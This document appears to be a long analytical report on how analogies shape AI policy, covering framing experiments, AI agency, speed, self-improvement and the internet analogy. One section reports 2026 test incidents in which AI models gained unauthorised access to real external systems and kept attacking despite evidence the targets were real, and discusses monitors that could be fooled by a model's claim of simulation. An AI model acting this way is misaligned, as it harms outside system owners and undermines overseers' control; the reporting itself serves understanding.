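Irrelevant resemblances can also influence what people recommend. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked 42 political science students how to resolve a fictional international crisis. The descriptions included details that were irrelevant to the crisis but recalled earlier events, such as Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, or the Vietnam War. Many people remember Munich as a warning against giving way and Vietnam as a warning against getting involved. The students' recommendations varied with these details.

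In two companion studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated hypothetical players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional who played the same position. Coaches judge players for a living, so expertise evidently doesn't fully protect people from this effect. Because there were so few participants, the studies are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

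### Comparisons as causes and as justifications

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) is the best-known argument that analogies influence real decisions. Khong examined how Lyndon Johnson's administration decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send American ground troops to the South. Officials compared the situation with Munich, the Korean War and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954.

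Khong argued that the comparison with Korea had the most influence. It suggested that American forces could stop a communist North from taking over the South, but that too heavy an attack on the North would bring in China, as had happened in 1950. The comparison therefore helps explain why the administration intervened and why it escalated gradually when harsher options were available.

The historian Ernest May argued in 1973 that policymakers tend to take the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it fits, as Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) recount in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*.

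On the rival view, leaders decide first and find a comparison afterwards. Johnson publicly cited Munich as a reason not to make concessions in Vietnam, and Vladimir Putin has cited it to justify aggression against Ukraine. Since such different leaders have used it, the comparison looks like a justification chosen after the decision. People's attitudes to military intervention also correlate with whether they prefer comparisons with the Second World War or with Vietnam, as one would expect if the attitude came first.

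Khong replied that officials used these analogies in private, where they had no public to win over. This helps his case only somewhat, because officials have to persuade each other in private too. His point about gradual escalation is stronger, since someone who merely wanted an excuse to intervene did not need a comparison that also gave reasons for restraint.

Gilovich's experiment partly supports Khong. The students did not choose the cues, so the cues must have influenced their recommendations and not the other way round. But the students had no earlier position to defend, unlike Johnson's advisers or a senator with a record on technology.

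Whether a comparison is sound depends little on whether people used it to reach a decision or found it afterwards to justify one. The order matters more for what criticism can achieve. If politicians mostly choose comparisons to fit their decisions, showing them that a comparison fails will rarely change how they vote.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Much of the belief that metaphors are powerful rests on experiments with single words. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report that called crime in a fictional city either a beast or a virus. Readers of the "beast" version leaned more towards law-and-order measures, while readers of the "virus" version gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But Maas notes that a majority of "virus" readers, though a smaller one, still favoured law-and-order measures.

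Gerard Steen and colleagues followed this up in 2014 with four experiments. They added a version of the report with no metaphor, and in two of them they also asked for people's views beforehand. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whichever word the report used.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since their original study, and that researchers needed up-to-date measures of it. They reported two new experiments in which the metaphor again had an effect. They may well be right, but an effect that takes such careful measurement to detect is unlikely to be large in an ordinary political argument, where people hear several metaphors at once and often already have a view.

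Writers on AI policy sometimes claim much more. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, calls strategically chosen metaphors "highly persuasive" and considers public views of AI especially vulnerable to them. Stone cites earlier experiments for the general claim and offers a system for classifying metaphors, but does not run a new test of their effects.

### How historical analogies affect public opinion

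Comparisons with a past event give people more to reason with than a single word does. Blair and colleagues ran three survey experiments on a total of 4,444 Americans. Participants read about a foreign policy problem and a president's response, and the researchers varied whether and how the president used a historical analogy to justify the response. On average, using an analogy raised the perception that the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, compared with using none.

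Historical analogies won the president more support than appeals to gut feeling did, but no more than other reasoned justifications, such as expert recommendations. The analogies may therefore have worked because they gave a respectable reason, rather than because they drew on history.

Blair and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier experiments found weak effects or none. They thought analogies might be more persuasive in foreign policy because the public knows little about a crisis when it begins and relies on what leaders say. The same may be true of AI regulation, which is unfamiliar to most people, although many now have their own experience of AI to compare with what politicians tell them.

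The effect can also depend on what the audience already believes. Blair and colleagues cite a study from Chile in which comparing police brutality with repression under the Pinochet dictatorship increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it, such as those on the left. If comparisons about AI work in the same way, comparing AI to the internet will mainly reassure people who already distrust regulation, and comparing it to the atomic bomb will mainly alarm people who are already worried.

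### Experiments on descriptions of AI

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 of Americans' own metaphors for AI. Such a collection can show how people see AI, but not whether the metaphors produced their opinions or merely express them. To find that out, researchers have to randomly assign people different descriptions of AI.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in humanlike language changes how people see it. They analysed responses from 815 Americans, most of whom read articles about language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. Some versions described how models "think and make the decisions they do", while others referred only to the mechanisms behind them. The evidence favoured no difference between the two kinds of language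 on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control to AI, and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which suggested that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factor (how much better the data fit a change than no change) was above 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and about 37 for confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether the articles increased their fear of losing control.

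Of these AI experiments, this one comes closest to testing a comparison with an earlier technology, but it still isn't a close test. The nuclear comparison was one remark among pages of argument about danger, so we can't tell what effect it had. The result on safety testing is also weak because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and checked for a change only within this group. Some of the apparent change could therefore come from the questions. They asked the same question about society both times, so that result is more reliable. The study didn't measure support for regulation.

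The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) deals with regulation. The institute, which advises campaigners on how to communicate, tested messages about AI in three surveys with a total of 7,867 American adults. A message that AI can "amplify" the biases in society improved people's understanding that AI is not inherently objective and accurate. Another message, which combined the claim that AI "echoes" bias with a point about who holds power, improved their understanding that AI can cause harm.

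The surveys also measured support for policies such as independent audits of training data and a federal department for AI. The institute does not report that either metaphor raised this support, but people in its interviews talked about more government regulation after hearing the amplifier metaphor.

Even the effects on understanding may not be due to the metaphors. According to the FrameWorks Institute's account of its methods, the "amplify" messages combined the metaphor with a plain explanation of how biased data lead to biased results, while the comparison group read no message. A fair test would have given that group the same explanation without the metaphor. The surveys also date from July 2022 to March 2023, when chatbots were new to most people or not yet available.

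Other experiments show that a text can change people's views on AI policy without using a comparison. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account, which made claims about AI itself, lowered support for regulation and increased support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. In an older experiment, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found more support for AI among people who read about it as social progress than among those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pandora's box is a comparison, though with a myth. The two descriptions also differed both in their imagery and in whether they presented AI as good or bad.

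Evidence on lawmakers is rare. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a London School of Economics blog article, describes an experiment on American state legislators. Stories engaged them in AI policy about as well as expert information did, and legislators of both parties were as engaged by ethical harm as by economic competition. This is useful to anyone trying to get AI onto the agenda, but a story can interest legislators without changing their positions.

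### How large an effect the evidence supports

When a leader justifies a decision with a historical analogy, a reasonable estimate of the immediate effect on American adults is 7 percentage points. This may be too high for AI, since it comes from foreign policy experiments in which nobody argued back. A single metaphorical word probably has a smaller effect, often one too small for researchers to detect. Neither estimate applies to politicians or officials, who know more about the subject and usually have positions to defend.

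None of these experiments isolates the effect of comparing AI with the internet, the printing press, electricity, calculators or nuclear weapons. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving everyone the same passage about AI, adding a comparison with the internet for one group, a comparison with nuclear weapons for another, and an equally long argument without a comparison for a third. They could then ask everyone whether the government should license the most capable models. Until someone runs such a test, claims that one of these comparisons has made the public complacent or fearful are guesses.

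A shift of a few points could still matter in a close vote, and Hou and colleagues caution that small effects might build up with repeated exposure. A comparison may also influence the people drafting a policy more than the public, if it limits the options they think of, as the fortress story limited the students' ideas. Surveys that ask people to approve or reject a given policy would not detect this effect.

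## Agency, speed and self-improvement in AI and in earlier technologies

Whether a comparison with an earlier technology is sound often depends on AI's agency, speed or self-improvement. Two people can agree that AI has "agency" and still expect quite different behaviour from it, so these terms need definitions specific enough to check.

Agency, speed and self-improvement also matter to different risks. A person can misuse a chatbot that has no agency, by asking it for dangerous information. Arguments about misalignment depend on agency, because a misaligned system is hardly a danger unless it can act on its aims. The worry that laws and schools will adapt too late depends on speed, and the fear of an intelligence explosion depends on self-improvement.

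### Thermostats, autopilots and agents

A thermostat is an example of automation. It turns on the heating when a room gets colder than a set temperature. It follows a rule that somebody wrote beforehand, and anyone can list everything it will do.

An aircraft autopilot makes thousands of small adjustments that nobody specified one by one, so it has some autonomy, but only within a fixed task. Its designers chose the kinds of goal it can have, such as holding a height or following a course, and the controls it can move. When conditions go beyond its limits, it typically disconnects and the pilots take over.

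An AI agent doing open-ended work starts with a goal and general tools, such as a web browser and the ability to write and run programs. It works out the steps itself and often adds intermediate goals that nobody gave it. Because the programs it writes can do almost anything a computer can do, the agent's designers can't list its possible actions in advance.

Three questions tell these cases apart:

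1. Does the designer choose the steps, or does the system?
2. Could the designer have listed all the possible actions beforehand?
3. When the usual route fails, does the system stop, or does it look for another one?

Here, a system has agency if it chooses its own steps from a range nobody could list, and looks for another way to reach its goal when one fails. This definition applies wherever the final goal came from, although the goal's origin matters a good deal.

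*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the printing press, electricity and the internet mostly amplified the power of people and organisations that already had some, whereas certain AI systems now exercise power themselves. Its examples include systems that screen job applicants and decide on loans. But a program that scores loan applications is much closer to an autopilot than to an open-ended agent. Although it may have a large effect on people's lives, the bank chose its task and its possible answers. The claim that AI has become a new kind of actor in society needs better examples.

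### What happened in the 2026 tests

Better examples came from security testing. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened during exercises that required a model to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

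People set the goal of each exercise, but nobody told the models to take the steps that led them into other people's systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 worked through a series of intermediate goals and tried another route when one failed. Researchers who see AI as a cultural technology, like print, doubt that it is an agent at all. Their view fits a chatbot that answers questions much better than it fits these runs.

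Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later tested this by restarting the models partway through their runs and changing the evidence. Mythos 5 carried on attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that they had been reckless.

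The assessment found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The incidents are direct evidence for the modest version of the misalignment argument, in which an AI system pursues a goal people gave it by means they would never have accepted. They give little support to the ambitious version, in which AI systems form lasting aims of their own and hide them.

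It is uncertain how often newer models would do the same. In a similar exercise built by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was also judging its own products, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wide access for a separate investigation.

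No printing press, generator or warhead does anything like this. The closest precedent is probably the computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine over a network without further instructions. But an ordinary worm repeats a procedure that its author wrote, so it acts autonomously only within a fixed task. Someone who understands the procedure can block it everywhere at once, which is harder to do with a system that looks for another route when blocked.

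### Whether people still hold control

A serious reply to all this is that agency in a machine doesn't take control away from people and institutions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that a long chain of events connects a more capable model with any effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when somebody deploys the model, and companies, regulators and users can intervene at many points along the way. Many of the limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, such as a bank's rules about who may move money. A model couldn't remove those limits by improving its own design, so they think their argument holds even if AI becomes self-improving.

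Much of this matches how people use AI agents now. Anthropic found that in a typical session with Claude's coding tool, people make most decisions about what to do and the model makes most decisions about how to do it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Outside limits can also work. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour in tests.

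The incidents still pose a problem for the reply. They happened in evaluations rather than in marketed products, so the harm came before the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect it. The limit that failed was also external, and an ordinary human mistake caused the failure. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

The number of agents makes it hard for people to watch them directly. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Software screened every action beforehand. In a month it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Other monitors check the records afterwards. They flag about 100,000 a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer,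 according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. People decided how this system works and can change it, but AI and other software do most of the watching. That software can also fail. One kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, uses the history of chess to question how much people contribute when they work with a machine. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for many years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the essay, that advantage ended around 2013. Players can still ignore a computer's advice, so chess shows only that people can stop improving a machine's decisions, not that they lose the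 power to overrule them. But the power to stop an AI agent is useful only to someone who can tell that something is going wrong. Saying that "people are still in control" can therefore mislead if they have the authority to intervene but don't know enough to use it.

### Three kinds of speed

People who say that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies may mean its capability speed, its uptake or the institutional response to it. Capability speed is how fast the systems improve. Uptake is how quickly people and organisations start using them, and how much. Institutional response is how fast laws, courts, schools and safety practices adjust. AI could easily be fast in the first and slow in the other two, which would match neither the expectation of sudden upheaval nor the expectation that everyone will have time to adapt.

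The best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities are improving is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then has an AI agent try the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

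In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Twenty months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. (Going from one hour to 27 in that time works out at a doubling every 4.2 months, but METR had added harder tasks in between, so the endpoints aren't strictly comparable.)

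METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon of 27 hours describes the difficulty of the tasks. It does not mean that the model works for 27 hours, or that it can do everything a professional does in that time. The figure is also closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 27 hours than to what someone familiar with the project could do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

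### How far to trust the time horizons

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow has held up better than its estimates of the horizons. METR treated the human completion times as exact, although some rested on few attempts or on estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be about 12 hours or about 62.

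Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For longer tasks, the relation between length and difficulty was close to what METR had assumed, so this mostly affects the early part of the trend.

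A larger doubt is whether the trend applies to work that is hard to check. Computers can check automatically whether a program runs or a sum is right, and developers use such checks to train models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

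Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and Google with the length expected from the models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the expected length was 33 times the actual one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Converting benchmark scores into task lengths is uncertain and may explain some of the gap, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Overall, the evidence for very fast improvement is strong for well-defined technical tasks and much weaker for the messy work that fills most jobs.

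Some earlier technologies also improved quickly. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had a force of about 15 kilotons of TNT, and the hydrogen device that the United States tested in 1952 had a force of about 10,400. That is almost 700 times as much, or a doubling about every nine months. The growth then levelled off, partly because armed forces had little use for even bigger bombs. The number of transistors on a chip doubled only about every two years, but kept doing so for decades. These examples show that how long growth lasts matters as much as how fast it is. We can't learn much about which technology changed the world faster by comparing doubling times, because kilotons, transistors and hours of human work are such different units.

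### Uptake and the response of institutions

Adoption of generative AI looks fast or slow depending on whether one counts users or hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. But most people used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the survey probably misses the heaviest users, and that social media or smartphones would be a fairer comparison than personal computers, which were expensive.

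Newer figures suggest that uptake is very uneven. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for the country's working-age population, while people in Nigeria used it only 0.2 times as much as expected. Programmers have taken up AI quickly. In 2026, Claude Code alone accounted for 4.5% of all public code contributions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At Anthropic itself, AI had at least a collaborating role in more than 90% of research and development work by August.

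Because adoption of AI is uneven, slow uptake in the wider economy is limited evidence about how soon AI could speed up its own development. The argument that AI will change the economy slowly, as electricity did, is about offices, factories and hospitals. Self-improvement requires only a handful of AI companies to change how they work, and they have already done so.

Institutional response is harder to measure, but some delays are on record. Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident, which is almost two doublings at METR's rate. Measurement has also fallen behind. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable horizons above 16 hours, and it published results on longer tasks in November. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues write that regulators concentrate on the late stages of an AI system's life, such as deployment and monitoring, after its makers have made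 the most important design choices.

If a law took two years to go from first draft to enforcement and the trend continued, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time. The effect on society would be smaller than a hundredfold, for the reasons Fithian and Naam raise, but a rule written around what models can do today would probably describe systems that nobody used any more. Rules that refer to test results or the amount of harm, rather than particular abilities, would become outdated more slowly.

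### Machines that help to make better machines

Self-improvement also has precedents. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that could cut very accurate screws. Such a lathe needs an accurate screw to guide its cutting tool, so good lathes helped to make more good lathes. But the lathes only made the parts. Engineers still had to design better lathes, and faster lathes did not speed up their thinking.

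Computers help design the chips used in later computers. Engineers specify what a chip should do, and software works out how to place and connect billions of transistors, which nobody could do by hand. Faster chips then run the design software faster. This loop has continued for decades without runaway acceleration. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, but the doubling time did not keep shrinking, and the industry needed far more researchers to maintain the pace.

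The way to check a claim of self-improvement is to ask which part of the work the technology does. It may make components, as a lathe does, or solve a design problem that people have set, as chip-design software does. Or it may do research, which means choosing what to investigate, running the experiments and deciding what the results mean. Only a technology that does research takes over the part of the improvement loop that has always depended on people.

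AI now does some of the work of improving AI. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The strongest form of self-improvement, called recursive self-improvement, would be an AI system that designs its own successor with no human involvement. That has not happened, according to an Anthropic report described by The Decoder.

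### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely by itself. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

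The 26% figure is less exact than it sounds. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation, so Anthropic was using its own models to rate its own models. If the raters applied the same standard to both months, the rise since February is too large to be mainly an artefact of this self-rating, but the exact share depends on how one divides up the work. It is also unclear from the figure whether the 26% includes the parts of the work that matter most.

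A better measure of self-improvement is whether progress has sped up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating this. They estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on a combined index of benchmark scores (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

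There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. The finding that progress at one leading company has sped up is still credible, but the view that AI is the main reason is an informed guess.

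### When feedback speeds growth up and when it fades

Even if AI is speeding up AI research, progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the capability of its AI, by whatever measure. The next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research because the easy ideas have been used up, but the better AI also speeds up the research. The next doubling will take less than 12 months only if research is now more than 1.5 times as fast.

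Suppose an AI's capability first doubles in 12 months, and each doubling makes the next one require 1.5 times as much research. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, the second doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third takes 6.75 months, and growth speeds up. If each doubling makes research only 1.25 times as fast, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 14.4 months, and growth slows down even though the AI is still helping to improve itself. If each doubling made research 1.5 times as fast, every doubling would take 12 months. Growth therefore accelerates only if each doubling speeds up research by a larger factor than it increases the work needed for the next one.

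Now suppose that 3 of the first 12 months are spent on something AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for large experiments to finish. AI speeds up only the other 9. If the company can keep the waiting time at 3 months, perhaps by buying more chips, growth still accelerates, but no doubling can take less than 3 months. If the waiting time also grows by half with each doubling, it soon adds more time than AI saves. The table gives the length of each doubling in months.

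| Assumptions | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research twice as fast, no bottleneck | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Research 1.25 times as fast, no bottleneck | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 |
| Twice as fast, bottleneck stays at 3 months | 12 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Twice as fast, bottleneck grows by half each time | 12 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 18.0 |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months. That is impossible, so some limit must eventually apply, and the disagreement is about how far AI gets before it does. Three of the four rows begin with an acceleration, including the one that ends with growth slower than at the start. METR's finding that progress has sped up is evidence against the second row if METR's guess about the cause is right, but the finding doesn't show which of the other three rows applies.

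The Next Web reports that human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part took. If Claude did its 26% of the research instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead.

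Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how large that effect must be to double the overall pace of progress. Because progress also comes from larger training runs, doubling the pace through better algorithms alone means finding improvements 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at about 10 times, with considerable uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

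The agreement between the two numbers is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If some experiments are indispensable, adding labour eventually stops helping, as in the last row of the table. Still, her calculation includes a serious bottleneck and gives rapid progress anyway, so the mere existence of bottlenecks does not refute it.

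After METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecast for AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff to 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down. One of the forecasters had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which lends the forecast some support. OpenAI, by contrast, expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments its researchers run, because research has many potential bottlenecks. The weak results on judgement tasks suggest that deciding which experiments are worth running is one of them.

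### Generality, ease of copying and the technologies side by side

Two more features often decide whether a comparison holds. Generality is the range of work a technology can be used for, which is wide for electricity and AI and very narrow for calculators. Ease of copying is how cheaply someone with one working example can make another. A trained AI model is a computer file, so anyone who gets hold of it can copy it at almost no cost, although running it takes expensive chips and training a new one takes far more of them. Arguments about dangerous technology spreading between countries depend heavily on this feature, which is the main reason controls that work for uranium may not work for AI.

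In the table, "indirect" means that a technology helped people improve it but did none of the research itself. The entries for earlier technologies describe the period when those technologies were spreading.

| Technology | Open-ended agency | Capability speed | Uptake | Self-improvement | Generality | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | In some systems, towards goals that people set | Time horizons double about every 3.6 months on checkable tasks | 40% of US adults by August 2024, but few working hours | Does part of the research on its successors | Very broad, though uneven in quality | Easy with the model file; running it takes costly chips |
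| Internet | None | Fast; traffic roughly doubled each year in the late 1990s | From about 14% of US adults in 1995 to about half in 2000 | Indirect; engineers share work over it | Very broad | Easy for software, hard for cables |
| Printing press | None | Slow; the hand press changed little in 350 years | Over 200 European towns by 1500 | Indirect; books spread technical knowledge | Anything on paper | Moderate; needs skilled makers and metal type |
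| Electricity | None | Gradual | Decades | Indirect; it powers the factories that make generators | Very broad | Hard; needs power stations and wires |
| Calculator | None | Fast in the 1970s, mostly in price and size | About a decade | Indirect and slight | Arithmetic | Easy for a factory, but every copy is a physical object |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Nearly 700-fold in force from 1945 to 1952, then levelled off | Nine countries in about 80 years | None | Very narrow | Hard; needs enriched uranium or plutonium |
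| Genetic engineering | None, though altered organisms can spread unaided | Fast since the 1970s | Quick in laboratories, slower in farming and medicine | Indirect; engineered microbes make enzymes for further work | Medicine, farming and some industry | Organisms copy themselves; designing one takes a laboratory |

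## The internet and the case for light regulation

Senator Ted Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and on 8 May 2025 he opened a hearing on AI by asking Congress to learn from "the dawn of the internet". In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he says that Washington chose a style of regulation that was "intentionally and decisively a light touch", while Europe chose heavy rules. In 1993 the two economies were almost the same size. America's is now more than 50% larger, which Cruz puts down to technology and shale energy. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

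1. In the 1990s Washington regulated the internet lightly, and Europe regulated it heavily.
2. American firms came to lead the world, and European firms did not.
3. The difference in regulation was a main cause of the American lead.
4. The results were good on balance.
5. AI resembles the internet in the respects that made light regulation work.
6. So Congress should regulate AI lightly and stop the states from regulating it heavily.

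Cruz states the first two premises and clearly implies the third and fourth. His only support for the fifth is a remark that AI may be at least as transformative as the internet. That is a real similarity, but a technology's importance doesn't explain why light rules would suit it.

The comparison is popular with business. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025), published the same day, a senior vice president compared AI's benefits to those of the internet. Sam Altman, who had suggested licensing the most capable models two years earlier, told the hearing that what happened with the internet needed to happen again.

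### What Washington did in the 1990s

The first premise leaves out the government's role in funding the network. The Defense Department funded the internet's ancestor, the ARPANET, from the 1960s. From the mid-1980s until 1995, the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the backbone that linked American universities, and for years it barred purely commercial traffic. A publicly funded centre at the University of Illinois developed Mosaic, the browser that brought the web to a wide public in 1993. At the hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, did not dispute Cruz's history but asked for continued investment in the NSF.

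Cruz cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as deregulation, which is about half right. Most of the act concerned telephones, cable and broadcasting. It let companies enter each other's markets, but it also made the local telephone monopolies lease parts of their networks to competitors. At the time, most users reached the internet over those telephone lines, so internet service, though almost unregulated itself, depended on a heavily regulated telephone network.

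The Telecommunications Act of 1996 contained the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send or show indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions in 1997 for violating the First Amendment. The internet was therefore lightly regulated partly because the Court blocked rules that Congress had passed.

Section 230 came from the same part of the Act and survived. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. That gave other services a reason not to moderate. Under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided, and a service may remove material in good faith without becoming liable. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

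Cruz relies most on a document from President Clinton. He told Fox Business that Clinton had signed "an executive order memorializing a light-touch regulatory approach", and in September 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said that Clinton had "signed into law an executive order". He seems to mean the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce of July 1997, which was a policy paper, not an executive order or a law. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, correctly says that Clinton "published" it. Clinton issued it with a memorandum telling federal agencies to follow it, but neither document bound Congress, the courts or any company.

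The error doesn't make the policy bad, but the Framework is an awkward basis for an argument by analogy. Although it said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions, it also warned governments not to assume that their rules for telephones, radio and television would fit the internet. By the same reasoning, nobody should assume that the internet's rules fit AI.

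Congress passed several more internet laws in 1998:

- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protected services that took down infringing material when a copyright owner complained, and banned tools for breaking copy protection.
- The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.
- The Internet Tax Freedom Act barred new state taxes on internet access. Cruz calls it a ten-year moratorium, but the original lasted three years and Congress kept extending it.

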